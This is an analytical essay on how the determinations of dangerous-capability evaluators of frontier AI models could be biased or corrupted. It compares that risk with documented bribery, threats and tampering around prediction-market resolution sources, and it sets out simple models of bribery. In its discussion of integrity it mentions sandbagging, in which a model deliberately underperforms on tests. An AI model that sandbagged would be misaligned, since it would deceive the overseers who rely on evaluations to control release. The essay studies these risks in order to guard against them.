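# Integrity of evaluators who judge whether AI models cross dangerous-capability thresholds

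## What does an evaluator of dangerous capabilities decide, and what does integrity mean here?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that would cause harm on a very large scale, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests during development and again before release, and have promised to act on the results. The promise is in a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds and sets out what follows when a model crosses one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. Someone must then formally decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, and this decision is called the determination.

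Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations if its competitors do not.

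Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at AI systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a similar threshold but specifies that the help must be meaningful compared with what the same novice could do with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for models that could substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose skill is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

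Evaluators can't directly measure whether a model gives "significant help", because that would mean letting amateurs try to build a weapon. They use proxies instead, such as whether the model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses that such proxies need careful validation with experts in the field. Even with a good proxy, someone still has to argue why the result puts the model above or below the threshold.

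### From test result to release

An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests a model and reports what it can do. The evaluator first tries to draw out the model's full ability. OpenAI, for example, tests a version that almost never refuses a request, on its highest settings and with the best supporting software, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Some tests are automatic, such as banks of questions or puzzles in which the model must break into a practice computer system. Others need people, such as experts who probe the model freely or researchers who run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools like internet search.

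A grader, which may be a person, a panel or another AI system, then turns the evidence into a score or verdict. At AISI, language models mark open-ended answers against rubrics written by specialists, and staff calibrate these graders against human experts' scores. Even so, AISI advises against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

The score then goes to the people who decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative" score, which suggests that the model may have reached the threshold. An internal committee reads the results and can conclude that the model has crossed, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The determination does not depend on the score alone. It also reflects, in OpenAI's words, "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound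 the tests were. If the model has crossed, the committee assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders make the final decision on release.

OpenAI went through this whole chain in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet tighter security controls, and it kept testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing attacks on known software flaws. Because that material might have been in Astra's training data, the evaluators built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While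 working on these, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also built a complete attack on a hardened browser. *Path to Astra* (2026) records that OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September.

Anthropic's determinations on chemical and biological weapons in 2026 were closer calls. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. In June it had reached the same verdict on the previous model, Mythos 5, and described it as much less clear than its earlier judgements. Anthropic had similar difficulty with a threshold for automated AI research, writing in February that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic,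 2026). When a verdict depends this much on judgement, there is room for someone to bias it.

### The people along the chain

The person who runs a test, the grader who scores it and the executive who acts on it may all have different employers. Senior management makes the final decision at both companies, and outside evaluators contribute evidence. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside evaluators contributed others. AISI wrote in its early account that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

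An external reviewer, unlike an evaluator, examines a company's own risk assessment and judges whether it holds up, and may do so without testing the model. METR, a research organisation, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR (2026) released an original and an updated version of the review, each with an appendix on how it had worked and what had changed between the two. METR assessed the quality of Anthropic's argument and left the decision to Anthropic. Months later METR tested Mythos 5.1 as an outside evaluator, so one organisation can hold both roles.

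This division of labour matters because a false verdict can start at any stage. A tester could leave out an awkward result, someone could loosen a grader's rubric after seeing the scores, or executives could disregard a sound report. A reviewer who sees only the finished document may be unable to detect any of this.

### Integrity, competence and independence

Integrity here means reporting what the evidence supports, no matter who gains or loses. That includes reporting when the evidence is inconclusive, even if nobody wants that result.

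An honest evaluator can still be wrong. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is, though Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial understatement was low. This was a lapse of competence. If someone had skipped the same techniques to keep a model under a threshold, it would have been a failure of integrity, even though the score might have been identical. An outsider who sees only the score cannot tell these cases apart. An evaluator's honesty also doesn't help much if the model deliberately underperforms during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, because the evidence itself is then misleading.

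Independence is the absence of ties that make a false report tempting, such as shares in the company, marriage to one of its employees, or the hope of another contract. Integrity is a matter of conduct, so a company employee may report a damaging result faithfully, while an outsider with no ties may take a bribe. Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers treat the two qualities separately. Reviewers should know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, should have reputational and other incentives to be candid, and should have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. An auditee-pays model, in which the company under examination chooses and pays its examiner, also creates a tie.

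Coerced reporting occurs when an evaluator changes, delays or withholds a report because of a threat or other pressure. Delay counts because a true finding may come too late to affect a model's release. Financial independence offers little protection against coercion, since an evaluator with no financial ties still has a career and perhaps a family that can be threatened.

### The comparison with betting markets

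People who settle large bets face the same problem in a simpler form. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. In January 2026, traders had put about $6 million into a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power by the end of the month, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. By then, monthly trading on such markets had grown from millions of dollars to billions.

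Every contract needs a resolution source, which is the report, map, sensor, leaderboard or person used to establish what happened and settle the bet. For the Khamenei contract it was "a consensus of credible reporting". Somebody must then check the source against the contract's terms. At Kalshi, one of the two big exchanges, a staff member does this. At its rival Polymarket, the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on the answer, and voters on the losing side forfeit part of their holdings to the winners.

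A bettor's payout therefore depends on the declared outcome, which can differ from what happened. A trader who has no power over a battle may still profit if someone alters the map that settles the bet, as has happened with a map of the war in Ukraine. An evaluator's determination can likewise differ from what an AI model can do. In both settings, a small number of people issue a verdict that affects a great deal of money, and anyone who wants a different verdict may find it easier to influence those people than to change the facts.

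Two quantities describe how exposed evaluators are to corruption. The cost of corruption is what an attacker must spend or risk to obtain a false verdict, including any bribe and the chance of getting caught. The profit from corruption is what the attacker gains if the false verdict stands. When the profit exceeds the cost, the evaluator's honesty has to prevent corruption that the surrounding safeguards should deter.

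The comparison with prediction markets has limits, because a market question normally has a yes-or-no answer, a closing date and evidence that anyone can check. Market verdicts can still be disputed. Traders staked over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. When he appeared in a jacket that arguably counted as one, Polymarket's voters changed sides several times before settling on "no". But everyone in that dispute could look at the same photographs.

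Capability verdicts often have none of these. In August, OpenAI did not say whether Astra had crossed the threshold, only that it could not rule this out. Verdicts also have no closing date. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it, so a correct "not crossed" can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Much of the evidence is also confidential, some of it for good reason. Anthropic may redact trade secrets and details that could help someone cause harm, and AISI does not want to reveal its full testing methods even to the companies whose models it tests.

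Errors and lies are therefore hard to expose. When a market is settled on a false report that an army has captured a town, people can look at the town. But if a company wrongly declares that a model cannot help to make a weapon, nothing contradicts the company unless somebody tries to make one. Even then, investigators would have to show that the attempt depended on the model's help. A false finding that a model has crossed the threshold is no easier to catch, because people would credit the extra safeguards with preventing a harm that the model could not have caused.

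### Which way the pressure runs

A developer usually benefits from a finding that its model has not crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI's determination that Astra had crossed one shows why. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and warned legitimate users that the new checks would sometimes interrupt their work. OpenAI still made that determination about its own model, so a motive to bias a finding does not show that anyone has done so.

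Other people may want the opposite answer, that the model has crossed the threshold. A rival could welcome the delay to a competitor's launch. A bettor who held a contract on "crossed" would win money, and a campaigner for stricter rules would have a striking example to cite. Even the developer might see some advertising value in a model officially too powerful for ordinary release. These are possibilities, inferred from who would gain, but they mean that a cautious verdict could also be dishonest. A company can reasonably decide to act as though a model has crossed a threshold while the evidence is unsettled, as OpenAI did in August, but the evaluator's report should still record how much doubt there was.

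## How have the sources that settle betting markets been corrupted?

People have targeted the sources that settle betting markets by offering a reporter bribes and threatening him, altering a map from inside the organisation that publishes it, inflating a music chart with fake plays and, allegedly, tampering with a weather sensor. The reporter's case is the best documented because he refused and published the messages. The false map entry appeared and bettors collected their winnings, but nobody has publicly established why the entry was made.

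### Bribes and threats to a reporter

On 10 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, an Iranian ballistic missile exploded in a wood outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported on the newspaper's live blog that the missile had hit an open area and injured nobody. He relied on the rescue services and footage of the explosion. Fabian (2026) recounts the next six days in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*.

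Polymarket ran a series of contracts called "Iran strikes Israel on...?", one for each date. The contract for 10 March paid "yes" if Iran launched a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil that day. It excluded missiles and drones that Israel intercepted, "regardless of whether they land on Israeli territory or cause damage". A warhead that blew up some trees therefore counted, but debris from an interception would not have, even if it had destroyed a house. "No" would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, according to *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

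Nobody disputed the explosion near Beit Shemesh, but the bet depended on whether a missile or a piece of one had caused it, and Fabian had written that it was a missile.

Bettors had some reason to ask for a correction, and the first person who wrote to Fabian may have done so in good faith. In a group chat, a user pointed out that the Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strikes on 10 March, and others suggested that the explosion came from the remains of an intercepted missile. Fabian answered that a fragment does not normally explode with the force of hundreds of kilograms of explosive, and that the military had confirmed to him verbally that it was a warhead. When the Post asked the military on 16 March, a spokesperson had nothing to add.

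Estimates of the money involved vary widely. The Post's analysis of trading data found that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and that bettors wagered another $7 million during the dispute. Fabian gives a total of more than $14 million, and *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it*, an interview with him in the Israeli business publication CTech, gives $23.1 million. The figures probably measure different things, since a total of all trades counts the same money each time a contract changes hands. By the Post's count, most of the money arrived after the missile had landed, when bettors were wagering on how other people would describe an attack rather than on whether one would happen.

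Fabian got the first email on the evening of the strike. A man calling himself Aviv claimed that the city and the ambulance service had corrected their own reports, and politely asked Fabian to update his or explain why it was right. Fabian explained. The next day, a man calling himself Daniel wrote that a reply that night would help him, many others and the State of Israel, and that Fabian would "gain a good source". When Fabian asked what the problem was, Daniel claimed that Israel had intercepted the missile and asked for a correction that night as "a great favor". He wrote again half an hour later and again the next morning. By then, Fabian was getting similar questions by email, on the chat platform Discord and on X. He looked up two of the X accounts, saw that both appeared to belong to Polymarket bettors, and understood why strangers cared so much about his report of a missile hitting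 a forest.

A forged screenshot of Fabian's exchange with Daniel then began to circulate. It replaced Fabian's real answer with one in which he thanked Daniel, said that the military had confirmed an interception, and promised a correction. Other users asked him on X whether it was genuine. A convincing fake might have given Polymarket's voters a reason to choose "no" without Fabian's cooperation or any change to the article.

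A journalist at another outlet told Fabian that an acquaintance wanted the report changed and that the change would be "negligible" for him. The journalist did not know the reason until Fabian told him about the bet. When the journalist confronted the acquaintance, the acquaintance admitted to having money on Polymarket and offered him the first bribe, a share of the winnings if he could persuade Fabian to make the change.

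Shortly after midnight on Sunday 15 March, a man calling himself Haim gave Fabian half an hour to change the report. Haim wrote that if Fabian made him and his associates lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". The alternative was to "end this with money in your pocket". He described Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and siblings, and accused him of manipulating the market. A caller who posed as a lawyer said that an American company had asked for an inquiry into this supposed manipulation. Fabian went to the police that day, while Haim sent him a countdown: "86 minutes left. You are the only one responsible for your life." More threats came before dawn on Monday.

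Accounts differ on how close Fabian came to giving in. He told the Post that he had considered making the change, "because it doesn't really matter", but decided that the bettors would come back with further demands once they knew they could make money this way. CTech reports that he never considered it, though he recalls there too asking himself whether such a minor detail mattered. In both versions, the lie would have been tiny and, as far as he knew, would have hurt only bettors on the other side, which makes it easier for a frightened person to justify.

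Later on Monday Polymarket condemned the threats. It then announced that it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their information to the authorities. It did not answer The Times of Israel's questions about whether it could help identify suspects or prevent such threats, or whether it knew of earlier ones.

Little is public about what the police investigation has found. In KNPR's *People who had placed online bets on the war tried to get* (2026), a radio interview broadcast on 20 March, Fabian said that he had given the police the sender's phone number and that they had identified the sender. He told CTech that the threats stopped because he published his account and the police acted. On Point's *How prediction markets have found their way into American politics*, a June radio programme that retold the story, mentioned his report to the police but no arrest or charge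 over the threats, so the claim that the police identified the sender rests on Fabian's word.

Haim's claim that he stood to lose $900,000 is also unconfirmed. The two "no" accounts the Inquirer named would have won about $400,000 each. The figure may have covered a group, since Haim wrote as "we", or he may have exaggerated it to frighten Fabian.

The pressure does not seem to have moved the market. Polyguana, a site that tracks Polymarket prices, showed "yes" at 99.75% on 15 March on its page *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026), with the outcome still in dispute. The contract was still open a day later, and KNPR's broadcast that Friday gave no final result. Two traders stood to win $1.6 million and $1.3 million on "yes", so large sums on that side also depended on Fabian's wording, but the threats he published all came from people who wanted it changed.

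Fabian warned in CTech that he might only be the first to go public, and that other journalists might already have altered articles or bet on what they knew. He offered no example, but one would be hard to find, because a reporter who took money to change an article would have reason to keep quiet, and the change would look like an ordinary correction. Failed attempts are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases.

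### An insider's edit

In November 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, apologised for a false entry on its interactive map of the war in Ukraine. Its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), which did not mention betting, acknowledged an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time. Staff removed the edit before the next day's work began, and the institute said the edit had played no part in any authorised assessment of the front line.

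Polymarket, however, used the map to settle bets on the war. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that bettors had put $1.3 million into a contract on whether Russia would take the town of Myrnohrad by 15 November. Russian troops were on the outskirts, but hardly anyone expected the town to fall in time. Some who had bet that it would stood to make a profit of up to $330 for every dollar staked.

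Just before the Polymarket contract on Myrnohrad settled, someone edited the map to show Russian forces in control of a key intersection in the town. There was no sign of such an advance on the ground. Polymarket paid the people who had bet on a Russian capture, and by morning the advance had disappeared from the map. Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when Responsible Statecraft published its report.

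The exact timing of the edit is unclear. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the false capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington and many hours before the night the institute named. The same time on 16 November would fall within that night, so one of the accounts may have the wrong date. Both accounts describe the edit as false and short-lived, and 404 Media found that it coincided with the settlement of the bet.

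On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from the map's credits and from its website. A source with knowledge of the incident indicated to Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the person. The institute did not confirm this or say whether it had investigated internally. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone paid for the edit, or that the person who made it had placed a bet. The timing and the disappearance of the entry make a link to the bet likely, but the motive could have been a bribe, a private wager or something else.

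Tracing the winners would be one way to find out. Anyone can see Polymarket's bets on a public ledger called a blockchain, but the accounts do not carry their owners' real names. David Szakonyi, co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, told On Point that outsiders can follow the money from account to account but usually cannot identify the person behind it. Investigators can do so if they can compel a cryptocurrency exchange to hand over its records. Szakonyi believes that US prosecutors did this before they charged a special forces soldier with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The soldier has pleaded not guilty. Responsible Statecraft mentions no comparable inquiry into the Myrnohrad bets.

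Trading data alone can suggest that something is wrong without showing what it is. Szakonyi's group examined three and a half years of large Polymarket bets on unlikely outcomes, those priced at roughly 20% or 30%. On military and political questions, these bets won slightly more than half the time, when they should have won at most a third of the time. On culture and sport, they won about 14% to 16% of the time. Szakonyi reads this as a sign that insiders are betting on what they know. That is the more natural explanation, since officials and soldiers know about many operations in advance, but a bettor who knew that somebody was about to falsify a map would produce the same pattern.

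### A suspect sensor and fake streams

An attacker can also interfere with what the publisher measures instead of targeting its staff. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, complained to the police about its sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings people were using to settle bets. The complaint is good evidence that the service suspected tampering, but it does not establish who was responsible or whether that person had placed a bet.

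Unlike a reporter, an instrument can't be threatened or bribed, but someone with access to it may be able to change its reading without persuading anyone to lie. The staff who publish the reading would then report a false result in good faith, so questioning them about their honesty wouldn't reveal the tampering.

The same is true when someone fakes the activity that a statistic counts. In 2026, artificial streams, which are plays generated to raise a song's total, moved a music chart on which people had bet, and the correction came too late for the bet. The fake plays alone don't prove that someone was trying to win a bet, because people have other reasons to push a song up a chart. Proving it would take evidence of who arranged the streams and what they had staked.

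### Weaknesses the cases share

The most obvious weakness is reliance on a single source. At least two other organisations, DeepState and Liveuamap, publish maps of the war in Ukraine, and comparing the institute's map with theirs can expose an odd entry. Bettors made that comparison after an earlier contract, on the city of Kupiansk. On 29 October 2025, just before that contract settled, the institute's map showed Russia controlling a railway there, and the other two maps did not. The disagreement justifies only suspicion, because front lines are often uncertain and honest mapmakers can differ. Responsible Statecraft also quotes a saying among Polymarket's bettors that credits their wins to skill and blames their losses on rigging.

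Naming more sources helps only if they have checked the facts separately. If several outlets repeat one reporter's account, a bettor who changes that account may change the apparent consensus too. According to CTech, the missile contract depended on official confirmation or a consensus in the media. One of Daniel's complaints was that another publication was already quoting Fabian, and his screenshot came from The Economic Times, an Indian news site.

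When a market settles at a fixed time, a false report can be profitable even if it is soon corrected. The Myrnohrad edit had to last only until Polymarket paid out, so whoever made it did not need to fool people at the institute or its readers for even one working day. Leaving the question open also carries a risk. The dispute over the Beit Shemesh missile gave people time to look for better evidence, but it also gave them days to place larger bets and pressure Fabian.

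If a contract's outcome depends on one detail, an attacker knows exactly what to change. Kate Knibbs, who covers prediction markets for the magazine Wired, told On Point that an outcome can depend on how an individual journalist words a story. More precise rules do not remove the problem. Struct, a site that displays market data, lists the rules of a similar contract for 25 March. They required a missile, drone or bomb to hit Israeli ground, excluded the West Bank and Gaza, and required either that Iran claim the attack or that someone confirm it came from Iranian territory. These conditions settle some arguments in advance, but each adds a fact that somebody has to report, often within hours and during a war.

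The institute removed the false advance within hours. That was soon enough for its ordinary readers, but the market had already paid out, so the correction did little for people who had bet against a Russian capture. The institute now puts a note on the map while staff are changing it and another when the day's version is final. A market operator could avoid settling on unfinished work by waiting for the final note. They would offer less protection against an employee who could post both a false advance and a false "final" notice, and the institute has not said who controls the notes.

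Finally, neither Fabian nor the institute had agreed to settle bets. The institute told 404 Media that it "emphatically" did not consent to the use of its maps for betting. Fabian learned about the contract only after the messages started, and he told the Post that he would not normally have made further inquiries about a small explosion that hurt nobody. His reporting was careful enough for readers of a live blog, who mainly wanted to know whether anyone was hurt, but bettors then needed it to answer a technical question worth millions of dollars. People who do not know that they are judges have no reason to ask a colleague to confirm each finding, restrict who can edit it or plan for threats. Evaluators of AI models at least know that a company may act on their results, so they can take these precautions before anyone pressures them.

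## When does it pay to corrupt a judge, and does adding judges help?

An attacker who cares only about money will try to corrupt a judge when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost. Call the gain from a false verdict G, and the chance that the verdict stands long enough to pay out p. The attacker spends B on a bribe or other expense, and runs a chance q of getting caught and suffering a penalty F. The attack pays when

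p × G > B + q × F

G is the profit from corruption, and the right-hand side is its cost. The judge will take a bribe only if it outweighs their conscience and fear of punishment. A deal is therefore possible only if some sum is large enough for the judge to accept and small enough for the attacker to offer.

UMA is a cryptocurrency oracle, a service that tells automated contracts what has happened in the outside world. Its token holders vote to settle Polymarket's disputes. UMA's designers accepted that anyone could corrupt such an oracle "for a price", so their original design aimed to keep the cost of corruption above the profit. They measured the cost as the price of 51% of the voting tokens, and the profit as the most an attacker could take from all the contracts that relied on the vote combined. The participating tokens therefore had to be worth about twice the profit. If the margin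 became thin, token holders could raise the fees on contracts, and the foundation behind UMA would use the money to buy and destroy tokens, which should make the remaining ones more expensive.

This is the inequality with p set to 1 and q × F set to 0. UMA's designers assumed that no court or police force would punish an attacker, so the price of the votes had to be enough on its own to deter an attack.

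### From one judge to five

Suppose an attacker would gain $900,000 from a false verdict, the amount that the man who threatened Emanuel Fabian said he stood to lose. Suppose also that each approach to a judge has a 0.3 chance of being exposed, and that exposure cancels the verdict and brings the attacker a penalty worth $500,000. With one judge, the verdict stands with probability 0.7, so the expected gain is $630,000 and the expected penalty is $150,000. The attacker breaks even with a bribe of $480,000, so any judge who would accept less is at risk.

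If five judges decide by majority, the attacker must buy three. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three approaches stay secret is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the chance of exposure rises to about 66%. The expected gain falls to $308,700 and the expected penalty rises to $328,500. The attacker would lose money on average even if the three judges asked for nothing. If two judges refuse before three accept, the attacker has made five approaches, and the chance of exposure is about 83%.

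Extra judges help here mainly by making exposure more likely, so the result depends on when exposure comes and whether it harms the attacker. The false advance on the Ukraine map, for example, had to last only until Polymarket paid out. If a bribe is exposed after the payout, p stays at 1, and if nobody can identify the attacker, F is effectively zero.

| What exposure does | Break-even bribe, one judge | Break-even total, three of five judges |
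|---|---|---|
| Cancels the verdict and brings the penalty | $480,000 | Below zero |
| Brings the penalty after the payout | $750,000 | $571,500 ($190,500 each) |
| Nothing, because the attacker is out of reach | $900,000 | $900,000 ($300,000 each) |

If the attacker can't be punished, a three-judge panel only forces them to split the same money three ways. That still helps if each judge would demand more than $300,000, but the protection is much weaker than the first row suggests.

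The calculation also assumes that the attacker must corrupt judges separately. If all five work for one employer, the attacker may need to win over only the manager who assigns their work or signs off their report. That single approach carries a 0.3 chance of exposure, and the break-even bribe is back at $480,000. A funder who can end all five judges' grants creates the same weakness. If the judges share a data source, the attacker can falsify the data without approaching any of them. Five honest evaluators who read the same falsified test log will reach the same false verdict, and their agreement will make it look more reliable.

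### Threats make bribes cheaper

A judge's price also depends on what happens after a refusal. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, modelled pressure groups that can both bribe and threaten. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice that Colombian drug cartels offered to judges and officials. In the model, doing a corrupt favour costs an official an amount c, which covers conscience, secrecy and the risk of detection. If the group can only bribe, the official accepts a bribe b when b is at least c. If the group also threatens harm worth t for refusing, the official accepts when

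b ≥ c − t

An official who would otherwise demand $100,000 will accept $20,000 if refusing would bring them harm worth $80,000, so a small bribe doesn't show that the pressure was small.

The group pays the bribe only if the official gives in, and pays to carry out the threat only if the official refuses. In the model, any group that exerts pressure uses both, because combining a small bribe with a small threat costs less than using a large bribe or a large threat alone. When threats are possible, groups that could not afford to use bribes alone also exert pressure, so corruption becomes more common.

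Threats also affect who takes the job. Officials facing a group that uses threats end up worse off by the threatened harm, t, whatever they do. Those who refuse the bribe suffer the harm, and those who accept get a bribe that is t less than what they lose by taking it. Able people, who could earn more elsewhere, foresee this and stay away. Dal Bó and his co-authors mention higher wages as one response, but the quality of officials at any given wage is still lower than it would be without threats.

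The model covers threats of lawsuits and smear campaigns as well as violence, and these are easier to pass off as legitimate. It implies that giving officials legal immunity can reduce corruption where courts are weak, because pressure groups can no longer use false accusations to threaten them with prosecution. Where courts work well, immunity mostly protects corrupt officials.

Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found evidence of the trade-off between bribes and threats. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, but criminals used more violence against them. The improvement came from changes in how politicians behaved in office rather than from better people entering politics. The study therefore gives more direct support to the idea that criminals turn to threats when bribes stop working than to the prediction about who takes the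 job.

Threats also weaken the case for large panels. An attacker has to pay every judge who takes a bribe, but one act of violence can frighten many people at once. Dal Bó and colleagues describe how the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded in 2002 that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In some voting schemes, each judge reports a fact, and those in the majority share a reward. A judge who expects the others to tell the truth then has a reason to tell it too. The truth serves as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without consulting each other because they expect others to choose it.

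*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) showed how an attacker could exploit P, the reward for voting with the majority, to get people to vote for a false answer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. The attacker promises anyone who votes for the false answer slightly more than P, but only if that answer loses. Suppose the truth is "no", P is $100, and the attacker offers $101.

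| | You vote "no" (true) | You vote "yes" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "no" | $100 | $101, from the attacker |
| Most others vote "yes" | $0 | $100, the normal reward |

A voter earns more by voting "yes", whatever the others do. If everyone votes that way, "yes" wins, the condition for the bribe is never met, and the attacker pays nothing, so B in the inequality falls to zero.

The attacker still needs enough money to make the promise believable. If nearly half the voters take the offer and the attack fails, the attacker owes each of them $101. The attack also assumes that voters care only about the payments. Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin mining has a similar weakness and has survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of winning.

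Buterin considered several repairs. One lets the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in this round, so an attacker has to corrupt every later round too. But if the attacker openly pays everyone in some distant round, voters in earlier rounds also have a reason to cooperate with the attacker. Another repair makes voters put down large deposits and takes more from the losing side when the vote is close. The attack still works, but the promised bribe must exceed the deposit. In a third, voters coordinate so that a slim majority tells the truth while the rest collect the attacker's money. This breaks down because each voter in the honest majority would earn more by switching. He concluded that such schemes were only partly salvageable. A later reply on an Ethereum research forum, *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, argued that even the basic scheme might be somewhat resistant,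 though the repairs were probably better.

The attack is so cheap because judges are rewarded for agreeing with the majority. A judge on a flat fee who expects the rest of the panel to be corrupt loses no pay by dissenting, so even a mild preference for honesty makes dissent worthwhile. Under the majority-reward scheme, the same judge would lose $100 by dissenting.

UMA's *Known Issues* includes a version of the attack and acknowledges that a bribe could cost much less than buying the tokens. It assumes that a corrupted vote makes the tokens worthless, which gives holders as a group a strong reason to resist. But the collapse would hit honest voters too, so a small holder who can't change the result is better off taking the bribe whether the attack succeeds or fails. UMA calculated that a bribe of just over twice the normal reward could win over half the voters.

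Its proposed defence was to let token holders vote to raise the reward whenever someone offered a bribe. That might work against a public offer if the vote finished in time, but it would do little against a private offer that most holders never heard about.

The same document describes what UMA calls parasitic usage, in which people write unregistered contracts that depend on UMA's votes. Corrupting the votes is then more profitable than UMA calculates, so the system can look safe when it isn't.

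### How UMA settles a dispute

Most Polymarket contracts never reach a vote. According to UMA's *FAQs*, someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, which they lose if the answer is wrong. Anyone can challenge the answer during a set period, commonly between two hours and two days, by putting down a bond of their own. If nobody does, the answer becomes final. On Polymarket, people can challenge a proposed result twice before token holders vote on it, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site.

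To vote, holders must stake their tokens, which means locking them up so that UMA can take some as a penalty. They have 24 hours to submit a sealed vote and another 24 to reveal it. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of all staked tokens agree on it. Anyone who votes for a losing answer or fails to vote loses 0.1% of their stake to those who voted for the winning one. Sealing the votes stops people from copying each other, but the reveal lets a briber check that a voter voted as agreed.

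The high threshold also makes it easier to block a verdict. Holders of just over 35% of the stake can prevent any answer from winning, and the question then moves to the next round. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the current system launched in 2023 with a rule that allowed a question to be deleted if it had not settled after four such moves. An attacker who gains from delay therefore needs far fewer votes than one who wants a false answer.

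In *Fact vs. Fiction* (2025), a reply to its critics, UMA put the usual turnout at about 23 million tokens and the number needed to decide a vote alone at about 15 million. The largest active voter had 2.07 million. At the price UMA used, roughly $1.40 per token, 15 million tokens would have cost $21 million if the attacker bought them from people who had already staked them. An attacker who bought and staked other tokens would increase the turnout, and so would need about 43 million, worth $60 million before the purchases drove up the price.

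Some bets are larger. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that traders were disputing the outcome of that market in June 2026. An interim agreement had been reached, but the contract required a "permanent" one. An attacker could win only what others had bet on the opposite side, not the full $345 million. But an attacker can use one block of tokens to decide several contracts before anyone reacts.

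Bribery could be much cheaper than buying control. The 0.1% penalty on 15 million tokens comes to about $21,000, and voters on the winning side don't pay it. UMA set the penalty so that someone who got every vote wrong would lose roughly what they earned from staking. To deter corruption, it relies instead on holders' fear that a corrupt result would destroy the token's value before they could sell, since they must wait a week to withdraw their stake.

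Some voters don't need a bribe, because they have already bet on the answer. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data, which found that people who ruled on disputed contracts often held positions in them. Such a voter is both attacker and judge, so B is zero. Holding a bet doesn't prove that anyone voted dishonestly, and one small holder rarely decides a result. A group of voters with the same bet could have much more influence, even if they never spoke to each other.

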